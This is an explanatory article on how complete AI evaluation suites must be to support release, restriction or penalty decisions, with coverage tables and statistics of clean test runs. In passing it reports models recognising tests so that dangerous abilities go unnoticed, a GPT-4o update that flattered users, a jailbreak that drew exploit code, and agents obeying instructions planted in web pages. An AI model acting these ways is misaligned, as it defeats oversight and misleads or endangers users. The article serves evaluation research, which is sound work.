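# Completeness of AI evaluation suites as a basis for release decisions

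## Release decisions and the tests behind them

An evaluation suite is the full set of tests that a developer and any outside testers run on an artificial intelligence (AI) model before anyone decides whether to release or restrict it. The developer may offer the model to everyone, offer it to a few customers or keep it in the laboratory. A government may restrict the model or fine the company. Test results supply much of the evidence for these decisions, but they never cover everything the model could do, because a general-purpose model accepts any text a user types and no tester can try it all. Decision-makers therefore have to reason from the inputs that testers did try.

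The maker of a pocket calculator faces a small version of the same problem. Before the first batch is sold, an engineer enters some sums and checks the answers. If they are all correct, the maker must still decide whether getting those sums right is enough to justify selling the calculator.

### What a suite contains

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers help it do its best. This help, called elicitation, covers careful prompting, software tools, extra computing time and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Without it, a low score may mean only that the testers prompted the model badly. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do in a given setting, such as whether it lies or takes actions nobody assigned to it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* lists both behaviours as findings that may lead a developer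 to postpone a release.

Safeguard tests check the protections that a developer puts around an ability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks them. The tester tries to get past the protection, and a method that succeeds is called a "jailbreak". In the calculator example, the engineer tests capability by looking for the largest numbers the calculator can multiply, propensity by watching what it displays when a hurried user presses two keys at once, and a safeguard by dividing by zero, which should produce an error message. The three kinds of test are easy to confuse in practice. A model that refuses to answer a biology question gets the same zero as a model that does not know the answer, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends that testers separate refusals from real limits of ability.

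The methods differ in the effort they take and the conclusions they can support. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with automatic scoring, which is quick to run but shallow. In red-teaming, experts probe the model by hand and follow up whatever looks promising. In a human uplift trial, people attempt a task with and without the model, and the difference in their success measures how much the model helps. According to the Frontier Model Forum, red-teaming and uplift trials take longer and need experts, but they cover more complex situations and reveal more about risk outside the laboratory.

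Developers run tests in-house and also bring in outside evaluators. NPR quotes an estimate that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Some specialise, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology. Outside evaluators bring knowledge that a developer may lack, but their independence has limits. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because it has access to unreleased models and to computing power it does not fully pay for. Government bodies also run tests. Tom's Hardware reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards of one Anthropic model in June 2026, before the government let the model back on the market.

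### From a test score to a decision

Most large developers have written policies that set out in advance how test results should affect release. These safety policies, which many companies call frontier AI safety frameworks, list the dangers the company will test for and the steps it will take if it finds them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing.

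Nine also had capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or no release. The version of OpenAI's policy that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place during development.

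Testers cannot work out from wording of this kind which questions to put to the model. They first need a risk scenario, which describes how a model's use or behaviour could lead to a specific harm. Developers usually write these scenarios with specialists in the field. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of getting from such a scenario to a conclusion. The one that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer judged safe without safeguards. If the new model is broadly weaker, the developer infers that it is acceptable too. If it is stronger, testers can look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think a would-be attacker lacks, such as laboratory technique, and check whether the model supplies it. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate a large part of the scenario from start to finish and measure how much further people get with the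 model than without it.

Comparison rests on the assumption that general scores track dangerous skills, and a bottleneck test depends on experts choosing the right bottleneck. A simulation requires fewer such assumptions but costs far more.

Company staff weigh evaluation scores together with expert opinion when deciding whether to release a model. Company policies differ in how much discretion they allow. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it considers the science too young for fixed ones. Developers often test a model, fix the problems they find and test again before deciding. They then usually publish the evaluation results in a model report, or "system card". NPR found that these reports can give few details of how testers reached the results, so outside readers may learn that a model stayed below a threshold but not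 how hard testers tried to make it exceed that threshold.

### The possible decisions

Full release can mean two things. A developer may let anyone use the model through a website or programming interface while running it on its own machines, or it may publish the weights, the numerical parameters that let others run and alter a copy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek separated the two in a policy of 3 December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the website no longer includes approval for download. It also reports that DeepSeek plans to test candidates for download with the protections of its online service switched off, because a downloaded copy may not include them.

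In a staged or restricted release, only chosen users get access to a model. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer may also decide not to release a model at all. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Developers can take such steps without a particular test failure. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, it also delayed its next training run by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a safety risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve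 safety*.

After a model's release, a government can restrict it or its developer can withdraw it, and in June 2026 a restriction led to a withdrawal. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had acted because of a jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter against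 the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. During the dispute, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of trusted partners.

A fine differs from the other decisions because it penalizes the company for something it did or failed to do, and it need not change who can use the model. All of these decisions also arise with calculators. The maker can sell a calculator everywhere, supply it to a few schools first, keep the batch in the warehouse or recall it from shops. An authority can bar the calculator from hospital pharmacies or fine the maker.

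### Complete for which claim?

It makes little sense to call an evaluation suite complete without naming the claim it has to support. One test can settle whether a calculator gets 12 × 12 wrong when its battery is low, but that test contributes almost nothing to showing that the calculator multiplies correctly. Likewise, a suite for an AI model can be complete for the claim "this model fails task X under condition Y" and far from complete for "this model is safe to release", which depends on every serious way the model could do harm, with every kind of user and whatever tools they attach. DeepSeek's policy rests on the same point, since tests of the online service can be enough for opening the service but not for publishing the weights.

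Coverage is the share of the required risks, scenarios and conditions that have been adequately tested. A partial battery is a suite that does not test every risk, scenario or condition of use that a release decision depends on. A suite that is sufficient for one decision may therefore be a partial battery for another.

Arguments about whether testing was complete tend to merge three questions. One is whether the testers ran every test on the list. Suppose the calculator maker's list has addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but the engineer didn't test division. Anyone with the list and the test records can find this gap, and looking for such gaps is a completeness check.

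It is harder to settle whether each test was good enough. The engineer may have tested multiplication only with single digits, so the tick on the list would be weak evidence that it works. Someone who understands calculators has to check whether the test was adequate. SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra model before its release shows how the problem arises. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio ended up with four, while under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. SecureBio also cut the scope of its assessment. The cut affects what SecureBio tested, while the short time affects how far anyone can trust the tests it did run. A system card with a line for outside biology testing would look the same in either case.

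A developer can run every test on its list well and still miss a risk that nobody thought to include. Developers' policies differ in which risks they cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that, at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's policy covered harmful manipulation of people and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) as well as weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A Meta model could therefore meet every requirement in Meta's policy without being tested for manipulation. Test results don't reveal such an omission, because a risk missing from the list produces neither a failed test nor a blank entry. Developers can find it only by thinking afresh about how harm could occur.

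### Why release, restriction and penalty differ

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave an example much like the calculator. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and although one multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing every multiplication on the calculator would also take too long, even with modern equipment. With eight digits for each factor there are 10<sup>16</sup> pairs, which would take a little over 300 years at a million multiplications a second. The calculator will perform only a tiny fraction of these in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which, so the buyer reasonably wants all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs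 exist but can never show that there are none.

Taken literally, that is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's sentence, points out that a function with few enough inputs can have all of them tried, and that even in a larger one the tests do rule out bugs for the inputs tested. So the asymmetry belongs to broad claims. An AI model gets less from this concession than a calculator does, because its answer to the same question can vary from one run to the next, and a single good answer does not settle even that one question. (How many runs would settle it is a matter of sample size.)

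Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the device as a black box and argue for its correctness from its structure. This is mostly not possible yet for AI models, and the Frontier Model Forum lists methods for reading a model's inner workings among the advances that may improve assessments in future. Evaluators therefore have to rely on sampling, under worse conditions than the calculator engineer's, because some users of AI models search for exactly the prompt that the testers missed, while buyers of calculators don't look for the one sum that comes out wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

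The asymmetry between finding a danger and ruling one out matters most at release, because a developer that releases a model as safe is claiming that dangers are absent. A test run that turns up no harmful output or dangerous success supports that claim only as far as the tests reached. The claim also fails if any one of its parts fails. Dijkstra observed that if each of *N* components of a program is correct with probability *p*, the whole is correct with a probability of something like *p<sup>N</sup>*. Suppose a release rests on 20 independent conclusions that "the model cannot do this", each 95 per cent likely to be right. The chance that all 20 are right is about 36 per cent. Real conclusions share methods and so share mistakes, which changes the figure, but a developer still needs far more confidence in each conclusion than it wants in the whole claim.

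A restriction can rest on evidence that a model can do something dangerous, and one example may be enough. The controls on Fable 5 followed from a single reported technique. Further testing by Anthropic could not have changed the fact that the technique existed, but the company and the government disagreed about how much it mattered. A restriction can also rest on tests that fail to rule out a danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers took this precaution even though nobody had shown that the models would provide such help.

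To penalize a company for past conduct, an authority has to prove that the company broke a rule that binds it. A gap in the tests can help either side, depending on the rule. If the rule forbids a harmful outcome, the authority has to prove that the outcome occurred and that the company played a part in it, and the absence of a test proves neither. If the rule requires the test, failing to run it is itself the breach, so the authority could fine the calculator maker for never having tested division, even if every calculator in the shops divides perfectly.

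## What a test battery can leave out

If the calculator engineer tested multiplication only on new calculators with fresh batteries, she knows little about how reliably a three-year-old calculator with a weak battery multiplies. An evaluation suite for an AI model can leave similar gaps in several ways.

### Dimensions of coverage

The most visible dimension is the risk domain, the broad type of danger, such as fraud or biological weapons. Each domain contains many risk scenarios, and a result for one may not hold for another. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 22 models refused harmful requests. All of them refused most requests for hate speech about age, but many had low refusal rates for hate speech about gender, occupation or genetic information. A suite with only one question about hate speech could have produced a good or bad score, depending on which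 trait the question concerned.

A suite can also cover what a model tends to do and omit what it can do, or the reverse. The difference matters for agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by opening web pages or sending emails. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks for agents. One of these, WASP, hides an attacker's instructions in web pages. Attacks succeeded at least in part in up to 86 per cent of cases, but agents often failed to finish the attacker's task because they lacked the skill. A tester who counted only finished attacks would have concluded that the agents resisted them. A more capable model that was just as likely to obey the hidden instructions would finish more of the attacks.

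A test battery can leave out conditions of use, such as the tools a model has, the software around it, the user's language and the length of the conversation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, Anthropic ran pilot tests in which the model used a graphical interface, and found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results in the same environment. Text-only testing of either model would have missed most of this misuse.

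Many tests consist of one prompt and one reply. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that such tests miss requests that a user builds up gradually. In its example, recounted by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam step by step as help for a widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question can look harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, and failing the tested model if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate. The company also objects to measuring safety by refusal rates, since a model that refuses every question about suicide scores well but gives no help to someone in crisis. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its view that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Cisco, which sells security products, found that 15 models ranked differently under single-prompt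 attacks than under multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

Language gets even less attention. None of the 40 agent benchmarks systematically tests how results vary between languages, as Li and colleagues point out.

A test result describes one version of the model, with its safeguards either on or off, and may not hold for the other setting or for a later version. Developers sometimes change models after release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Results also depend on how much effort testers put into eliciting a capability, which can range from an afternoon of prompting to a month of fine-tuning.

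### Coverage as a table

A developer can use a table to count the gaps in a test battery. Suppose the developer cares about four risks, three conditions of use and two languages. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or cells, and the developer has run an adequate test in nine of them. Each cell contains a weight, explained below.

| Risk | Single question, English | Single question, Hindi | Long conversation, English | Long conversation, Hindi | Agent with tools, English | Agent with tools, Hindi |
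|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | tested (1) | tested (1) | tested (3) | empty (3) | empty (6) | empty (6) |
| Fraud | tested (2) | tested (2) | tested (6) | empty (6) | empty (12) | empty (12) |
| Cyberattacks | tested (5) | empty (5) | tested (15) | empty (15) | empty (30) | empty (30) |
| Biological weapons | tested (12) | empty (12) | empty (36) | empty (36) | empty (72) | empty (72) |

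The suite covers nine of the 24 cells, or 37.5 per cent, if a question about hate speech counts as much as an agent that can order laboratory supplies. Suppose instead that specialists weight the four risks 1, 2, 5 and 12, according to how much harm one successful attack could do. They weight the three conditions 1, 3 and 6, because a long conversation gives an attacker more help than a single answer, and an agent gives more still. Both languages count equally. The number in each cell is the risk's weight multiplied by the condition's weight. All these weights are invented.

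The weights in the whole table then add up to 400 and those of the tested cells to 47, so weighted coverage is just under 12 per cent. If the developer had put its nine tests in the heaviest cells, the tested weights would have added up to 318, or 79.5 per cent. The unweighted ratio is 37.5 per cent in both cases. It is most misleading when a developer starts with the cheapest tests, because single questions in English are cheap and are also in the column with the lowest weights.

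Real weights are hard to come by. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and the frequency of each kind of request in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which looks like a modest difference. But requests for sexual content are more than a hundred times as common. The formula gives about 11 unrefused requests per million queries for self-harm and about 9,000 per million for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print 1,200 for the latter, which does not follow from their own inputs.)

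If a developer weighted risks only by how often users ask about them, biological weapons would get almost no weight, so the developer also needs a measure of severity. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 have a principled basis for those levels.

The ratio also depends on how finely the developer divides the table. Splitting each cell by capability or propensity, safeguards on or off, and two levels of elicitation effort doubles the number of cells three times, to 192, and the same nine tests then cover less than 5 per cent. A developer could also raise its coverage by merging rows, without running another test. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only together with the list of cells, which someone other than the developer may need to write.

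### Empty cells in public benchmarks

One way to find what a test battery leaves out is to compare it with the risks named in laws and company policies. Zeng and colleagues did this with AIR 2024, a taxonomy that sorts the risks named in 8 government regulations and 16 company policies into 314 specific categories and 45 broader ones. They checked three leading benchmarks against the 45 broader categories. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covered 32. All three omitted automated decision-making, such as deciding who gets a loan, although rules in the European Union, the United States and China all address it.

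Those counts date from July 2024, and Zeng and colleagues closed the gap themselves with a benchmark that has prompts for all 314 categories in the taxonomy. It has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per category, and its main score is the share of requests that the model refuses. A developer could run the whole benchmark without learning how the model behaves in long conversations or as an agent, or what it can do once someone gets past its refusals.

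In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how well widely used benchmarks match the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, then chose five of these and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. A language model labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests, and experts labelled 597 questions by hand to check the model's work. Agreement between the model and the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

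One benchmark, MMLU, supplies 115,700 of the questions, so Prandi and colleagues calculated shares within each benchmark and averaged them. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2 per cent tested unreliable performance. These shares overlap because one question can carry several labels. Only 31 questions in the whole collection concerned offensive hacking, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 concerned autonomy. None tested self-replication or self-improvement, autonomous AI development, or evading human oversight.

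Even the full cells contain fewer relevant questions than their counts suggest. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination even if the model did not know the answer. Of the 9,502 questions that seem to test whether a model can handle images and sound, most only describe something visual in words.

The main limit of *Bench-2-CoP* is its choice of six tests, which are mostly general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and bias. MMLU, for example, was not designed to detect a model that copies itself to another computer. The six include none of the dangerous-capability tests that developers run themselves or commission from outsiders, often confidentially. Prandi and colleagues list tests from SecureBio among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but did not include them. The zeros therefore show that a developer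 could not demonstrate coverage of the European list with these public benchmark scores alone, but not that developers never test for these dangers.

Benchmarks for agents fill some of the gaps that Prandi and colleagues found. Li and colleagues sorted 40 of these benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, by ten kinds of risk. Six deal mainly with autonomy and loss of control, including self-replication and resistance to being shut down. Nine deal with several agents interacting and seven with attacks on an agent's memory. Seven touch on robustness, such as whether an agent stays safe when a user rephrases a request, but none deals mainly with it.

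Counting benchmarks by risk doesn't show how similar their test conditions are. In 34 of the 40 benchmarks, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simplified or simulated tools. Only one benchmark uses live systems. In 26, the agent has a fixed, limited set of tools. All nine multi-agent benchmarks combine a sandbox with limited tools, so most entries in the table's best-covered row are in the same column.

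Outsiders can find such gaps only if the makers of a test publish what it contains. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 72 state which risks they leave out. Li and colleagues checked their 40 benchmarks and five related resources for basic details, and 26 of the 45 were missing the number of tasks or the number of tools.

### Whether one cell can stand in for another

Empty cells matter partly because neighbouring cells do not always give similar results. A developer who tests a model only in a plain chat window therefore cannot reliably infer how it behaves inside agent software. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether results carry over between the two settings, using six models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests.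 Each model answered the questions directly and through three kinds of agent software, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

Two kinds of software each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model separately and combines the answers. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, from 75.9 to 68.6 per cent. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the splitting usually removed the answer options, so the tester was unintentionally giving the model an open question.

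Gringras tested five models on 220 matched questions, once with answer options and once without. Removing the options raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7 to 53.3 per cent and the score on the bias benchmark from 94.3 to 99.2 per cent. It lowered the score on MMLU, which measures knowledge, by 9.2 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option, while another language model judged the open ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring. Whatever the cause, the format could change a release decision, because the models would miss a safety threshold of 95 per cent on the bias benchmark with answer options and meet it without them.

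A developer cannot correct for the software by subtracting a standard amount, because its effect varies by model. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across models was close to zero. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, which is a strong conclusion to draw from four benchmarks, none of them about weapons or hacking. The study does not show whether tests of dangerous capabilities are more or less stable. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to build the test software, so a replication by another team would help.

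Li and colleagues compared whole benchmarks instead of formats, running 12 models on four agent benchmarks to see whether the four ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, where agents are told to carry out harmful tasks, and the safest on AgentDojo, where the data an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions.

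This result needs some caution because ten of the 11 models in the calculation scored zero on a third benchmark, InjecAgent, which therefore barely ranked them. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test whether models follow planted instructions, yet Claude Opus 4.6 followed them in none of InjecAgent's 50 cases and in every AgentDojo case. Li and colleagues take the AgentDojo score as evidence of a real weakness because models ranked similarly across most of that benchmark's settings, but a scoring error common to all the settings would produce the same pattern. The comparison shows that a developer can get opposite verdicts on one risk by choosing a different benchmark. It doesn't show which verdict is right, and that will stay unclear until someone rescores the answers independently.

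### What a sufficient set of tests would have to be

In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out the conditions under which a limited set of tests would prove a program correct. Their theory concerns the test criterion, which is the rule a tester uses to choose tests. For example, "ten multiplications of single-digit numbers" is a criterion that many different sets of tests satisfy. A set passes if the program gives the right output on every test in it.

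A criterion for choosing test sets is reliable if the program either passes every set that satisfies it or fails every one. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one set that satisfies the criterion reveals it. When a criterion has both properties, passing a single set that satisfies it proves that the program is correct. If the program contained an error, it would fail at least one such set because the criterion is valid, and then all of them because the criterion is reliable, so it could not have passed any.

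Suppose a calculator gets every product of two eight-digit numbers wrong and everything else right. The criterion "ten multiplications of single-digit numbers" is reliable, because every such set passes, but it is not valid, because no such set can reveal the error. "Any ten multiplications" is valid but not reliable, because some sets would reveal the error and others wouldn't. "Ten multiplications, at least one of them with two eight-digit numbers" is both reliable and valid, but a tester would have no reason to choose it without already knowing where the error could be.

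"Every possible multiplication" is also reliable and valid, whatever the calculator's errors, and needs no such knowledge. Testing every possible prompt is infeasible for a language model. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>5,000</sup> different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A suite can include only a sample of them, so the tester needs a reason to believe that the untested prompts would give the same verdict as the tested ones. For ordinary software, testers can sometimes find that reason in the code, if the program handles a whole group of inputs in the same way. Nobody can yet group a language model's inputs like this, and the changes with format, software and interface show that guessing the groups is risky.

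A second reason reliability fails is that a model's answers vary from run to run. The definition also assumes that the tester can tell a right output from a wrong one, and in many safety tests that judgment depends on the scoring method. When Gringras replaced the judging model with a program that looked for typical refusal words, four of five exploratory findings changed, and some reversed.

To be valid, the criterion would have to account for every serious danger, including those nobody has thought of. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, only two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Of the rest, 170 test for known risks with prompts fixed in advance, 33 search for new ways to produce dangers that researchers already anticipate, and five cover problems known from other areas of machine learning, such as a model's performance falling when its inputs differ from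 its training data.

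## What a clean result shows

A clean result is a test run in which the testers saw no harmful output and no success at a dangerous task. Suppose the calculator engineer picks 520 multiplications at random and the calculator gets all of them right. That is good news, but a calculator that gets one multiplication in a thousand wrong would probably have passed too. The rarer the error she needs to rule out, the more multiplications she has to try. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through the same arithmetic for AI safety benchmarks, including AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

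### The chance of missing a real danger

The harm rate, *p*, is the probability that one trial produces a harmful output under a fixed scoring rule. In a test of refusals, one trial is usually one prompt and one answer. A single trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others, the probabilities multiply, and all *n* trials are clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

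With a harm rate of 0.1 per cent and 520 trials, the chance of a clean run is 0.999<sup>520</sup>, or 59.4 per cent. A model that produces harm once in a thousand trials will thus pass such a benchmark more often than not. The tester would need 2,995 trials to reduce the chance of a misleading pass to below 5 per cent. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. The table gives the chance of a clean run for other harm rates and numbers of trials.

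| True harm rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A tester who doesn't know the harm rate can work backwards to an upper bound, the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 clean trials it is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174.

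The 5 per cent describes the method, which would give a clean result in at most one run in 20 if the true rate were 0.57 per cent or higher. The chance that this particular model is below the bound also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent. A rate of 0.57 per cent is not necessarily small, either. If users send a service a million requests a day of the kind tested, a model could give 5,700 harmful answers a day and still be within the bound.

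### From a clean run to a decision

To get from a clean run to a release decision, Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model is risky, with harm rate *p<sub>u</sub>*, with the hypothesis that it is acceptable, with a lower rate *p<sub>s</sub>*. A clean run has probability (1 − *p<sub>u</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup> under the first hypothesis and (1 − *p<sub>s</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup> under the second. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, [(1 − *p<sub>u</sub>*)/(1 − *p<sub>s</sub>*)]<sup>*n*</sup>. Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is risky by this ratio gives the odds after it.

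A run of 520 clean trials is strong evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one. Suppose a regulator starts with a 50 per cent probability that a model is risky, where a risky model causes harm in 0.1 per cent of trials and an acceptable one in 0.05 per cent. The clean run is 0.77 times as likely with a risky model as with an acceptable one, so the regulator's probability that the model is risky falls only to about 44 per cent. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7 per cent.

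The acceptable odds that a model is risky depend on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the loss from releasing a risky model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected loss when the odds that the model is risky are below 1/*L*. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio must be below 1/(*L* × prior odds).

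A regulator who considers a bad release 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a clean result to be 0.01 times as likely at the risky failure rate as at the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate is half the risky one, this takes 915 clean trials at a risky rate of 1 per cent, 9,204 at 0.1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent.

These numbers are less exact than they look, because they depend on the regulator's starting probability and on what "acceptable" means. If the regulator had started with a 10 per cent probability that the model is risky, 478 trials would be enough in the first case. If "acceptable" meant no harmful outputs at all, 459 would be enough from even odds. Kaur assumes the harm rates because developers have published few estimates, and doesn't claim to have invented the mathematics, which includes the rule of three from 1983. The formula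 gives the number of trials required for a given harm rate, but developers have to decide separately which harm rate matters. Nobody has a good estimate of the rate for biological weapons.

Testers can make a clean run more informative by also counting answers that give an attacker partial help, which raises the risky model's measured rate. Kaur calculates that with a fixed scoring rule and a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean run cannot even halve the odds that a model is risky if the risky model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, a larger benchmark of the same kind is the wrong use of resources.

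### One failure against a clean run

A single failure can count for less than the clean trials in the same run. In 520 trials with exactly one harmful output, that output is twice as likely from the risky model, because its rate is twice as high, but the other 519 trials are clean and count in the model's favour. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 × [(1 − *p<sub>u</sub>*)/(1 − *p<sub>s</sub>*)]<sup>519</sup>.

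At a risky rate of 0.1 per cent, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is risky by 1.54, while a clean run divides them by 1.3, so the failure is the stronger evidence. As the rate falls further, a clean run changes the odds less, while a single failure comes closer to doubling them. At 0.2 per cent, the clean run is the stronger evidence, because it divides the odds by about 1.7 while a single failure multiplies them by only 1.2. For 520 trials, the two results are equally strong evidence at a risky rate of 0.133 per cent, and this rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials.

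Kaur describes the clean run as the stronger evidence everywhere above that rate. This is correct about the size of the shift, but above about 0.27 per cent a single failure also favours the acceptable model, so a clean run outweighs a contrary failure only in the narrow band between those two rates. At a risky rate of 1 per cent, for example, a risky model would fail about five times in 520 trials and an acceptable one between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than the tester would expect from either, and closer to what the acceptable model would produce.

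All of this concerns how often a model produces harm. On the separate question of whether it can produce harm at all, a failure that testers can reproduce is far stronger evidence than any clean run. If the testing procedure reports a false success 5 per cent of the time when a model lacks the ability, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model has it by up to 20. When one good answer could create the danger, as a working recipe for a nerve agent could, the release decision usually depends on whether the model has the ability.

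### What counts as one trial

The formulas assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts are often related because their writers tend to start from a few dozen templates and vary the wording. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions carry less information than ten unrelated requests. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per family and *ρ* is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.57 per cent to roughly 2 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends using a statistical model of the dependence to calculate the reported figure.

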